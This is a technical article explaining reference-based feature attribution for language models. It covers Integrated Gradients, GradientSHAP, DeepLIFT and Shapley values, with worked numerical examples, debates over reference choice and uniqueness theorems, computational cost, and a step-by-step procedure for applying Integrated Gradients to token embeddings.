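# Reference-based feature attribution for language models: Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value

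## Explaining an output as a difference from a reference input

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a score that measures how much of the output it accounts for. This score is called the feature's attribution. Reference-based methods compare the output on the actual input with the output on a reference input, which represents the absence of the features, and divide the difference among the features. Many papers call the reference a "baseline". The best-known reference-based methods are Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, which date from 2016 to 2021. Their inventors tested them mostly on images and biological data. Text poses additional difficulties because a sentence consists of discrete symbols and has no obvious "absent" version.

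### From text to one number

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. According to *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025), a small model such as LLaMA-7B has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. For the largest systems of 2025, Press estimates 100,000 to 200,000 tokens and embeddings of 16,000 to 20,000 numbers. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and a matrix then turns the last position's final vector into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials.

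The model outputs one number for each token in the vocabulary, but an attribution method needs a single number, f(x). The analyst might pick the logit of the token that the model produced, its probability, its log probability, or the difference between its logit and another token's. These choices can give different explanations of the same prediction.

For example, suppose one word in a prompt adds 3 to the logit of every token in the vocabulary, and another adds 1 to the logit of "barking" alone. An attribution of the "barking" logit gives the two words scores of 3 and 1. But the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the word that scores 3 doesn't change any probability. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that logits have no absolute scale. One fix, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje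 (2017) proposed for classifiers in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, is to subtract from each feature's contribution its average contribution to all the classes. This reduces the 3 to 0 and leaves the 1 almost unchanged. Taking the difference between two logits also removes any contribution common to both.

The logit difference also helps separate the decisions involved in predicting a word, such as part of speech, tense and topic, which a score for the word alone mixes together. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave GPT-2 the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which helps determine that a verb in "-ing" must follow but little else. When Yin and Neubig instead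 explained why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the method identified "dog" as evidence. For "barking" rather than "walking", it identified "stop". They also tested contrastive scores on sentence pairs where grammar determines which earlier word matters, as "teenagers" does for "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive scores identified that word more reliably than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. This test assumes that the model relies on the word that matters grammatically, which it may not, so the result is only indirect evidence about what the model computes.

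Applied work does the same with groups of tokens. For example, *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on medical triage labels, explains the log-odds of answering HIGH against LOW, after adding up the probabilities of all the spelling variants of each answer. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, instead score input tokens by their influence on the whole predicted distribution, or on how sharply peaked it is. This suits translation, where several next words may be equally good and choosing one to explain would be arbitrary.

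### What the gradient measures, and where it fails

The gradient connects f(x) with the input using the least computation. It lists the rates at which the output changes when each input number changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass. For a language model, the gradient has thousands of numbers per token, one for each coordinate of the embedding, and the analyst has to condense them. One option is the length of the token's gradient vector, which measures sensitivity and has no sign. The other is gradient times input, which multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the same coordinate of the embedding and adds up the products. The result can be positive or negative. Gradient times input remains in everyday use, partly because it takes little computation. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their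 attributions, uses it because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per example.

The gradient and gradient times input measure different things. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments, x₁ and x₂, whose total value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which is useful for deciding where to put the next dollar. If x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000, gradient times input is $105,000 for the first investment and $10,000 for the second. These are their contributions to the final $115,000, and the first investment now ranks higher even though its gradient is smaller. Explaining the present output requires these contributions, which gradient times input gives exactly in a linear model.

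Neural networks are not linear, and there the trouble starts. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(u) is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise.

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, so gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. This gives x no credit, even though x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This failure is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so a small further change in it doesn't change the output.

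Deleting features one at a time and rerunning the model can fail for the same reason. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a two-input network equivalent to y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). When x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough on its own. Both inputs therefore get a score of zero, although together they account for the whole output. Two sentences in a prompt that state the same fact could produce this pattern.

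Gradient times input can also err in the other direction. Take a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99 the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.01 the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so the score jumps to 10.01, about a thousand times the output it is supposed to explain. (The bookkeeping balances only if the constant −10 inside the unit receives a score of its own.)

Shrikumar and colleagues found that this matters more on some tasks than on others. On images of handwritten digits, gradient times input did about as well as Integrated Gradients, which suggests that saturation was rare there. On simulated DNA sequences, the importance that gradient times input gave a pattern jumped suddenly once the pattern matched strongly enough and differed little among stronger matches, much as in the ReLU(x − 10) example.

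A language model's softmax can also saturate. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so at p = 0.999 it is 0.001. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which deals with tracing predictions back to training examples, shows that the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), with respect to the logits does not shrink as the model becomes confident. With log-probabilities, the shrinkage does not change how input tokens rank for a single prediction, because the factor 1 − p is the same for all of them. But it distorts comparisons between predictions, and it distorts sums over several output tokens because the tokens the model was surest of hardly count.

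When a method combines gradients from more than one point, the choice of which number to explain can also change the rankings of tokens. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran Integrated Gradients on a 7-billion-parameter model answering 120 trivia questions and changed only the number being explained. For the same output token, the rankings of prompt tokens had a rank correlation of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability (1 would mean identical order). The 0.47 is surprising because probability and log-probability always rise and fall together. At any single point, their gradients differ only by a factor of p, the token's probability, so they rank the prompt tokens identically. But p changes along the path from reference to input, so an attribution for probability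 gives more weight to the points where p is high. Some of the disagreement may be numerical error, because the integration was inaccurate on this model, but an attribution for a language model is still hard to interpret unless its author states which number it explains.

### The reference and completeness

Saturation arises because the gradient describes how f responds to small changes near x, while the change of interest may have happened farther away. To address this, the analyst chooses a reference input x′ and asks why the output is f(x) rather than f(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution of f at x relative to x′ as a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i. They justify using a reference by observing that people assign blame by implicitly comparing what happened with the case where the cause is missing.

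The comparison also supplies a budget. A method satisfies completeness if its scores always add up to the difference in output:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′).

Completeness is called "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT papers, "efficiency" in game theory and "local accuracy" in the SHAP literature. In the one-input example, the output difference between x = 2 and x′ = 0 is 1, so the single feature's score must be 1. With more features, completeness fixes only the total. The scores in the two-input network must add up to 1, but they could be ½ and ½, 1 and 0, or 7 and −6. Choosing among such divisions requires further principles, and the usual standard of comparison is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.

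The scores divide up the difference between the output and the reference output, so they change when the reference does. In the one-input example, x gets a score of 1 with a reference of 0, 0.5 with a reference of 0.5, and 0 with a reference of 1.5, where the output is already 1. All three scores are correct, but a reader can't interpret any of them without knowing the reference. Shrikumar and colleagues advise asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" An all-black image is a natural choice for a digit on an empty background, but choosing a reference for text is much harder.

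The contrast between inputs is separate from the contrast between output tokens that Yin and Neubig introduced, but the two can be combined. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the logits of "barking" and "crying" are 9 and 6 on the dog prompt, and 4 and 5 on the reference. The logit difference is 3 on the prompt and −1 on the reference, so the token scores must add up to 4. Each score is that token's share of the model's 4-unit shift toward "barking" over "crying" from the reference to the prompt.

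A complete method can also give misleading scores if the output to be explained is poorly chosen. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an output σ(x₁ + x₂), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The reference is x₁ = x₂ = 0, where the output is 0.5. If x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 0, the output is practically 1 and x₁ receives the whole difference, 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still practically 1, and each receives 0.25. The score of x₁ has halved, although it contributes 100 to the sum inside the sigmoid in both cases. Because a probability is bounded, features that push it in the same direction must split a limited difference. This is a good reason to explain logits, or differences between them, when comparing scores across inputs.

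The reference can also keep some tokens out of the explanation. A token that is identical in x and x′ contributes nothing to the difference between them, so the methods in this family give it a score of zero. This is useful for generated text, where the model's earlier words are part of the input for the next one. In Nguyen's experiment, those words received 29 percent of the total absolute attribution, compared with 25 percent for the user's question. Nguyen then gave those words their real embeddings in the reference, so that only the prompt could receive scores. This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the earlier ranking. Someone tracing an invented fact in a summary to the source document needs the restricted version, because the unrestricted one might show only that each word of the summary helped to predict the next.

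Gradient times input may look like a way to avoid choosing a reference. It has one built in. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the tangent at x in a straight line to the point 0, gives

f(0) ≈ f(x) − (x₁ · ∂f/∂x₁ + … + xₙ · ∂f/∂xₙ),

and on rearranging, the sum of the gradient-times-input scores is an estimate of f(x) − f(0). The method thus compares the input with an input of all zeros, and it assumes in addition that f is a straight line between the two. For the two investments that assumption holds. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 the estimate is 0 and the true difference is 1. In a language model the zero point is a set of all-zero embeddings, which corresponds to no valid text, so anyone who reports gradient times input has adopted a rather odd reference, perhaps without meaning to.

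The three methods keep the explicit reference but drop the assumption that the output changes linearly between the reference and the input. DeepLIFT records every unit's activation on the input and on the reference, then passes the differences back layer by layer from the output to the input. Its first preprint appeared in 2016 and a revised version in 2017. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. It therefore accounts for earlier changes in the output even when the output is flat near the input. It also first appeared as a 2016 preprint, and the standard paper followed in 2017. GradientSHAP, or expected gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over many references instead of using one. Gabriel Erion and colleagues presented expected gradients in a 2019 preprint and a 2021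 journal article. On the saturated two-input network, with zero as the only reference, all three methods give each input a score of ½.

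## The Shapley value and the ways to define a missing token

The Shapley value also splits the credit equally between the two inputs of the saturated network. Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule for dividing a joint payoff in a 1953 doctoral dissertation, as Serrano recounts in *Cooperative Games* (2007). For a language model, the players are tokens and the payoff is the output, such as a logit. The formula requires an output for every subset of the tokens, so the analyst must decide what to put in place of the missing ones.

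### A game with three tokens

A coalition game is a function v that gives a number v(S) to every subset S of the players. Take the phrase "not very good" and suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment model gives these scores when only the listed tokens are present:

| none | not | very | good | not, very | not, good | very, good | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |

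A token's marginal contribution to a subset is the change in v when the token joins it. For "good" this is 2 when it joins the empty set, 3 when it joins "very", −1 when it joins "not", and 0 when it joins the other two. The Shapley value settles on one number by letting the tokens arrive one at a time, recording what each adds on arrival, and averaging over all possible orders:

| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
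|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| not, good, very | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| very, good, not | −4 | 0 | 3 |
| good, not, very | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| good, very, not | −4 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | −2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The averages add up to −1, the score of the whole phrase. Many orders share the same marginal contribution, so it is shorter to sum over subsets. With n players, the Shapley value of player i is

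φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction is the share of the n! orders in which exactly the players in S arrive before i. For "not" the formula gives ⅓(−1) + ⅙(−1) + ⅙(−4) + ⅓(−4) = −2.5, as before.

Deleting one token at a time from the full phrase gives different scores: −4 for "not", 1 for "very" and 0 for "good". These add up to −3. "Good" scores 0 because "not very" already scores −1, the same as the full phrase.

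A third way to compute the same values makes them easier to interpret. Alone, "not" scores −1 and "good" scores 2, which sum to 1. "Not good" scores −2, so the combination adds −3. Combining "very" and "good" adds 1, and no other combination adds anything. The Shapley value divides each combination's effect equally among its members. "Good" therefore gets 2 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1, which shows that a modest score can result from large effects that partly cancel.

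Four axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely:

- Efficiency, or completeness: the scores add up to the value of the full set minus the value of the empty set.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them get the same score.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's score is the sum of that player's scores in the two.

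Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, because Shapley's own efficiency axiom also covers dummy players. Dividing the combined effects shows why no other rule satisfies the axioms. The −3 from "not" and "good" can be treated as a small game of its own. "Very" is a dummy in this game and gets zero, efficiency requires the other two scores to add up to −3, and symmetry makes them equal. Every coalition game breaks down into such pieces, and linearity allows their scores to be added up, so the axioms determine every score. They are principles of fair division, though, and Serrano describes the Shapley value as a normative answer, a proposal for what people ought to be paid. The mathematics doesn't settle whether a fair share of the credit is the right thing to report about a model.

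### What to put in place of an absent token

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) write in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that "machine learning models are not coalitional games by default". A model takes a complete input, so applying the Shapley value requires a rule for constructing one when only some of the tokens are present.

With text, the obvious way to treat tokens as missing is to delete them. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) does this with parts of a prompt. Game theorists usually set the value of the empty set to zero, but an empty string is still a valid input to a language model, so *llmSHAP* uses the model's response to it as the starting point. But deletion moves later tokens to new positions, and it doesn't suit methods such as Integrated Gradients, which need a reference of the same length as the input to draw a line between the two.

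The other approaches keep the sequence length and fill the positions of the missing tokens. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) compares the three main versions in the literature. Here x is the input, x′ is a reference, and (x_S; x′_rest) is the hybrid that takes the features in S from x and the others from x′.

The baseline version uses one fixed reference:

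v(S) = f(x_S; x′_rest).

If the reference repeats a filler token, removing the middle word of "not very good" gives "not [filler] good". Computing the value of each subset of tokens takes one run of the model, and the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). The weak point is the choice of reference. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with an input for sex and a reference of all zeros. Being male gets a score of 0 if the programmer codes male as 0, but −10 if the programmer codes it as 1 and adjusts the model to give identical predictions.

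The marginal version averages over references drawn from a distribution D, such as a collection of ordinary texts:

v(S) = E[f(x_S; X′_rest)], with X′ drawn from D.

By linearity, the result equals the average of the baseline Shapley values for the individual references. (Expected gradients average Integrated Gradients in the same way.) The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over D. They depend on whether the analyst draws each reference whole or assembles it from independently drawn features. In an example by Sundararajan and Najmi, f is the product of two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. At the input (1, 1), the scores add up to 0.5 with whole references and 0.75 with independently drawn features, because drawing the features independently lowers the average output from 0.5 to 0.25. Tokens depend heavily on their neighbours, so references assembled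 from independently drawn tokens are quite different from whole passages.

The conditional version fills the gaps with values that are probable given the features that are present:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

If only "San" is present, the next word will often be "Francisco". The conditional version therefore measures how well one could predict the output from knowing some of the tokens. It equals the marginal version when the features are statistically independent. Otherwise, the two can disagree about whether a feature matters at all.

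Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a model that computes f(x, y) = y² and never reads x. In the data, (x, y) is (1, 1) or (1, 2) with almost equal probability, and very rarely (5, 5). The input to explain is (5, 5), where the output is 25. The average output is practically 2.5. The three versions give the following values, with (1, 1) as the reference in the baseline version:

| Version | v(none) | v(x only) | v(y only) | v(both) | Score of x | Score of y |
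|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 24 |
| Marginal | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 2.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 11.25 | 11.25 |

In the conditional version, learning that x is 5 reveals that y must also be 5, so x gets half the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a fairness auditor might therefore conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature when it does not. They also trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten inputs, but the conditional version also gave scores to the other seven.

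Strictly speaking, this doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom concerns the game, and x does contribute in the conditional game. Chen and colleagues stress that every version satisfies the axioms for its own game, and that confusion arises when people apply them to the model. Symmetry has caused a similar dispute. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are independent and each is either 1 or 2. The probability of a 2 is p for x₁ and q for x₂. At the input (2, 2), the marginal and conditional versions both give x₁ a score of 1 − p and x₂ a score of 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats its inputs alike. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the result by arguing that the value farther from its average does more to move the output away from its average. That seems right if the goal is to explain why this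 output is unusual. But it means that two tokens with the same role in a model can get different scores merely because one is more common in the reference texts.

The conditional version spreads credit over correlated features, which can expose a model that relies on a protected characteristic through a proxy. It also avoids running the model on unnatural inputs, such as half of one sentence joined to half of another, as the other two versions do. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the conditional version for studying what information a prediction depends on, and the marginal version for studying the function that the model computes. Attribution for a language model usually has the second aim, for which the conditional version can be misleading. In the San Francisco example, it could give "San" credit even if the model reacted only to "Francisco".

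The conditional version is also hard to estimate. The simplest method averages the model's outputs over all examples in the data that match the input on the features that are present. If each feature value of the input occurs nowhere else in the data, the only match is the input itself, and every feature gets the same score regardless of the model. Long stretches of text seldom recur word for word, so a prompt would have much the same problem. Chen and colleagues think it is more promising to train a second model, either to generate the missing values or to predict the original model's average output from partial inputs.

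### Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem

Most papers that use Shapley values to explain models refer to SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), the framework that Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods, including DeepLIFT, give explanations of the same form, and argued from five premises that only one set of scores of this form is justified.

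1. A fixed rule turns every list of present and absent features into an input for the model. In other words, someone has already chosen the game.
2. The explanation is additive. It consists of a constant, the output with everything absent, plus one number for each feature that is present. It has no separate terms for combinations such as "not good", so their effects have to go to single tokens.
3. Local accuracy, which is completeness again: the constant and the scores add up to f(x).
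4. Missingness: a feature that is already absent from the input gets zero. If every token of a prompt counts as present, this premise has nothing to exclude.
5. Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution to every subset rises or stays the same, the feature's score must not fall.

Lundberg and Lee conclude that only the Shapley values satisfy all of these properties. Deleting one token at a time, for instance, is consistent but fails local accuracy, as in the "not very good" example.

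For the first premise they chose the conditional game, and they call its Shapley values SHAP values. To simplify computation, they then assumed that features are independent, which gives the marginal version, and that the model is also linear, which gives the baseline version with the average input as reference. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that popular SHAP algorithms such as KernelSHAP typically compute the marginal version. So a reader can't tell from the name "SHAP" alone which game produced a score.

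Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem does nothing to justify the choice of game. All three rows of the y² table satisfy every premise, and they disagree about whether x matters. Lundberg and Lee do state that the result holds for a given rule of presence and absence, so the objection is less to the theorem than to the way people cite it. Sundararajan and Najmi go so far as to say that the multiplicity of versions makes the uniqueness "meaningless". This is too strong, because once the game is fixed the theorem still excludes other ways of dividing the output. But an analyst who cites it in defence of token scores has defended the averaging and not the reference. Sundararajan and Najmi prove a separate uniqueness theorem for the baseline version, with axioms that concern the model itself. One of them says that a temperature's score must be the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Their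 theorem still takes the reference as given. (Integrated Gradients have a uniqueness theorem of their own, from different axioms.)

A second objection concerns symmetry. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) listed symmetry as an assumption, following a theorem about games that Peyton Young proved in 1985. Their 2017 paper dropped the assumption and claimed that consistency implies it. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample that shows this is false. Let f = x₁ · x₂ · x₃, with all three inputs equal to 1, and let absent features be almost always 0. The output is practically 0 until the last feature is added, so each feature gets a Shapley value of ⅓. A rival method that adds the features only in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, and scores each by how much it changes the output, gives scores of 0, 0 and 1.

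The rival method satisfies all the premises. Its scores add up to the right total because each step starts where the last one ended. It is also consistent, because each score is a single marginal contribution and so cannot fall if all of a feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Only symmetry rules the method out, because it gives unequal scores to three interchangeable features. Such a method is plausible for text, where one could score each token by how much it changes the output as tokens are added from left to right. For "not very good", this gives −1, 0 and 0, the first row of the table of orders.

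Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, reached the same conclusion with two features that are worth 1 each alone and 3 together. Removing them in a fixed order gives scores of 2 and 1, while the Shapley values are 1.5 each. Van Batenburg also found the faulty step in the original proof, which swaps two features in a way that is valid only if symmetry already holds. The formula printed in the theorem is also wrong. It combines the weights for subsets without feature i with differences for subsets that contain it, and in van Batenburg's test case its scores add up to 1 instead of 2. Van Batenburg restores symmetry, restricts both it and consistency to the features present in the input, corrects the weights, and proves that the Shapley values are then the only solution.

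Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the values agree with people's intuitions. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for a patient with either fever or cough but 2 for a patient with both. In another, three men scored 5, 4 and 0 and earned a joint profit equal to the highest score. The Shapley values are 1 and 1 for the symptoms, and $3, $2 and $0 for the men. People's answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the attributions from DeepLIFT or LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around one input. This supports the rule for dividing credit but doesn't help with choosing the game, since both stories specified what happens when a symptom or a man is absent.

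### The cost of exact values

A game with n tokens has 2ⁿ subsets, which is 8 for "not very good", about a million for 20 tokens and about 10³⁰ for 100. Naudot and colleagues point out that a program needs about n · 2ⁿ runs of the model if it evaluates the same subset again for each token. Saving the results reduces this to 2ⁿ. The marginal version multiplies the number of runs by the number of references.

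No algorithm is likely to compute Shapley values quickly for neural networks in general. Suppose a network f outputs 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, and each input feature independently takes one of two values with equal probability. The marginal Shapley values for an input x add up to f(x) minus the average of f, so a fast way to compute them would also give the average, and therefore the number of inputs for which f outputs 1. For some networks, counting those inputs is as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, and no fast method is known for that. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) uses this argument for networks with a single hidden layer and inputs of −1 or 1. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves more generally that, with independent features, computing the SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output.

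The argument doesn't work for the baseline version, because its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), which takes only two runs to compute. Marzouk and colleagues nevertheless prove that exact baseline values are also intractable for several kinds of neural network, although they are easy to compute for linear models and single decision trees. These are worst-case results about exact values, so they don't rule out approximation by sampling or provable bounds, which *Verified SHAP* (2026) develops for neural networks.

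The simplest approximation draws some orders at random and averages over them. Each order takes n + 1 runs and gives a marginal contribution for every token, and the estimates always add up to the correct total. Running each sampled order backwards as well improves the estimates. In the three-token game, the order "not, very, good" gives those tokens −1, 0 and 0, and the reverse order gives them −4, 1 and 2. The averages, −2.5, 0.5 and 1, are the exact Shapley values because no effect in this game requires all three tokens together. Of any two tokens, each arrives second in one of the two orders, so they share their joint effect equally. When an effect requires three or more tokens, the result is only approximate.

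KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples subsets instead of orders. It fits an additive model to the game by linear regression, weighted so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values when every subset is included. The weights favour very small and very large subsets. With 100 tokens, the single-token subsets together have about 25 times the total weight of the subsets of 50. When Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on tree models, KernelSHAP with paired subsets (each subset together with its complement) converged fastest on the datasets with 10 and 79 features. With 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features whose contributions varied most did best. Adding 100 irrelevant features to the smallest dataset also slowed those methods least. Long prompts probably resemble this last case, since many of their tokens hardly affect a given output.

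Even good sampling still takes a lot of computation. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain an image of a handwritten digit. According to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), an accurate KernelSHAP estimate can take thousands of forward passes per input, which is impractical for models that process images and text.

Using fewer players, for example by scoring sentences instead of tokens, reduces the computation. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) groups the parts of a text and uses the Owen value, a variant of the Shapley value for grouped players, which reduces the number of evaluations from exponential to quadratic. Naudot and colleagues try a sliding window, which varies only a few neighbouring features at a time and keeps the rest of the prompt. On lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, it generally matched the full Shapley values better than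 deleting one feature at a time did, but less well than the exact method with saved results. But the window can distort the scores badly. On "not very good", a window of two tokens gives −4, 0.75 and −0.5. These add up to −3.75 instead of −1, and "good" now counts as evidence against a good review.

Randomness in the model's answers causes a separate problem. Naudot and colleagues score each subset by how closely the model's written answer resembles its answer to the full prompt. If the model samples its words, two runs on the same subset can give different values. When they do, terms that should cancel don't, and the scores no longer sum to the difference between the value of the full prompt and the value of the empty subset. Reusing one saved answer per subset restores the sum but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Explaining a logit avoids the problem, because the logit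 doesn't depend on which word the model samples.

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one order takes 1,001 forward passes, and a hundred orders take about 100,000 for each reference. A backward pass gives the gradient for all 1,000 tokens at once. This is the main practical reason to use gradient-based methods, even though their scores equal the Shapley values only for some functions.

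## Integrated Gradients: definition, computation and token scores

For an input x and a reference x′, Integrated Gradients (IG) gives feature i the score

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here α marks a position on the straight line from the reference x′ (α = 0) to the input x (α = 1). The integral is the average gradient for feature i along this line, and the factor in front of it is how far the feature moves. Their product is the part of the output change that comes from feature i. A feature that is the same in x and x′ does not move, so it scores zero.

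### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at position α on the line. All the features move at once as α increases, so by the chain rule

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′), on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right. Sundararajan and colleagues require only that f be continuous and that the points where its gradient jumps be too rare to affect the integral, so the result still holds for networks with kinks from ReLU units. The same proof works for any smooth path from x′ to x, but the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal scores.

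For the saturated function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a reference of 0 and an input of 2, the point at position α is 2α. The gradient is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so its average is ½. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the full change in the output.

### Approximating the integral

A language model is too complicated for anyone to work out the integral by hand, so software evaluates the gradient at m points and takes the average. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and use the far end of each one:

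IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, with k running from 1 to m.

In the example, 5 steps put the points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 instead of 1. With 50 steps, 24 points fall before the kink and the 25th falls on it, where software normally sets the gradient of a ReLU to 0. The score is then 2 × 24/50 = 0.96. A single step uses only the gradient at the input and gives 0, the same as gradient times input. IG with very few steps can therefore have much of the saturation problem it was meant to solve.

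Better placement of the points can reduce the error without adding steps. Using the midpoint of each of the 50 steps gives exactly 1 in this example. The Gauss–Legendre rule spaces the points unevenly and weights them so that m points integrate any polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) adapts the spacing to the model. It measures how fast the gradients change at each stage of the path on about 1 percent of an image dataset, and uses the result to place the points for the whole dataset. This should work well if gradients change at similar stages for different inputs, which may be less true of prompts than of images.

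With 50 steps, IG takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, regardless of the prompt's length.

### The procedure for a language model

1. Choose the scalar to explain, such as the logit of the predicted token or the difference between two logits. For an answer of several tokens, Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, repeat the procedure for each one, with the earlier answer tokens as part of the input.
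2. Look up the embeddings of the input tokens, and of a reference with the same number of tokens. The reference might repeat the padding token, a filler that makes sequences equally long.
3. Keep everything else the same. This includes special tokens, such as the markers for the start of the text or the user's turn, the position of each token, and the attention mask, which tells the model which positions to ignore.
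4. Compute the m points on the line, moving all the tokens together.
5. Run the model forward and backward at each point, average the gradients, and multiply them by the input embeddings minus the reference embeddings.
6. Add up the coordinates of each token.
7. Run the model on the input and on the reference, and compare f(x) − f(x′) with the sum of the scores. The difference is the completeness gap.
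8. If the gap is large, increase m and repeat from step 4.

Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models*, a tutorial for the software library Alibi, applies IG to DistilBERT, a small model that classifies the sentiment of a text. The tutorial uses 50 Gauss–Legendre steps and explains the probability of the predicted class. The model classifies "I love you, I like you, but I also kind of dislike you" as negative. The scores measure contributions to that class, so "dislike" gets a positive score and "love" a negative one.

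The tutorial keeps the special tokens in the reference, so they have the same embeddings in the input and the reference and score zero. This holds only if the analyst applies IG to the embedding layer. At later layers, attention has already mixed information between positions, so a score belongs to a position and not strictly to the word in it.

In step 4, all the tokens have to move together. If only one token moved while the others kept their real embeddings, completeness would make its score equal to the change in output from replacing that token alone. This would be the same as deleting one token at a time, and it would fail in the same way under saturation.

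Step 3 matters because IG assumes that f is the same function along the whole line. If the software made a new attention mask for a reference of padding tokens, the mask would exclude those positions at the reference but not at the next point, and the output could jump between the two points.

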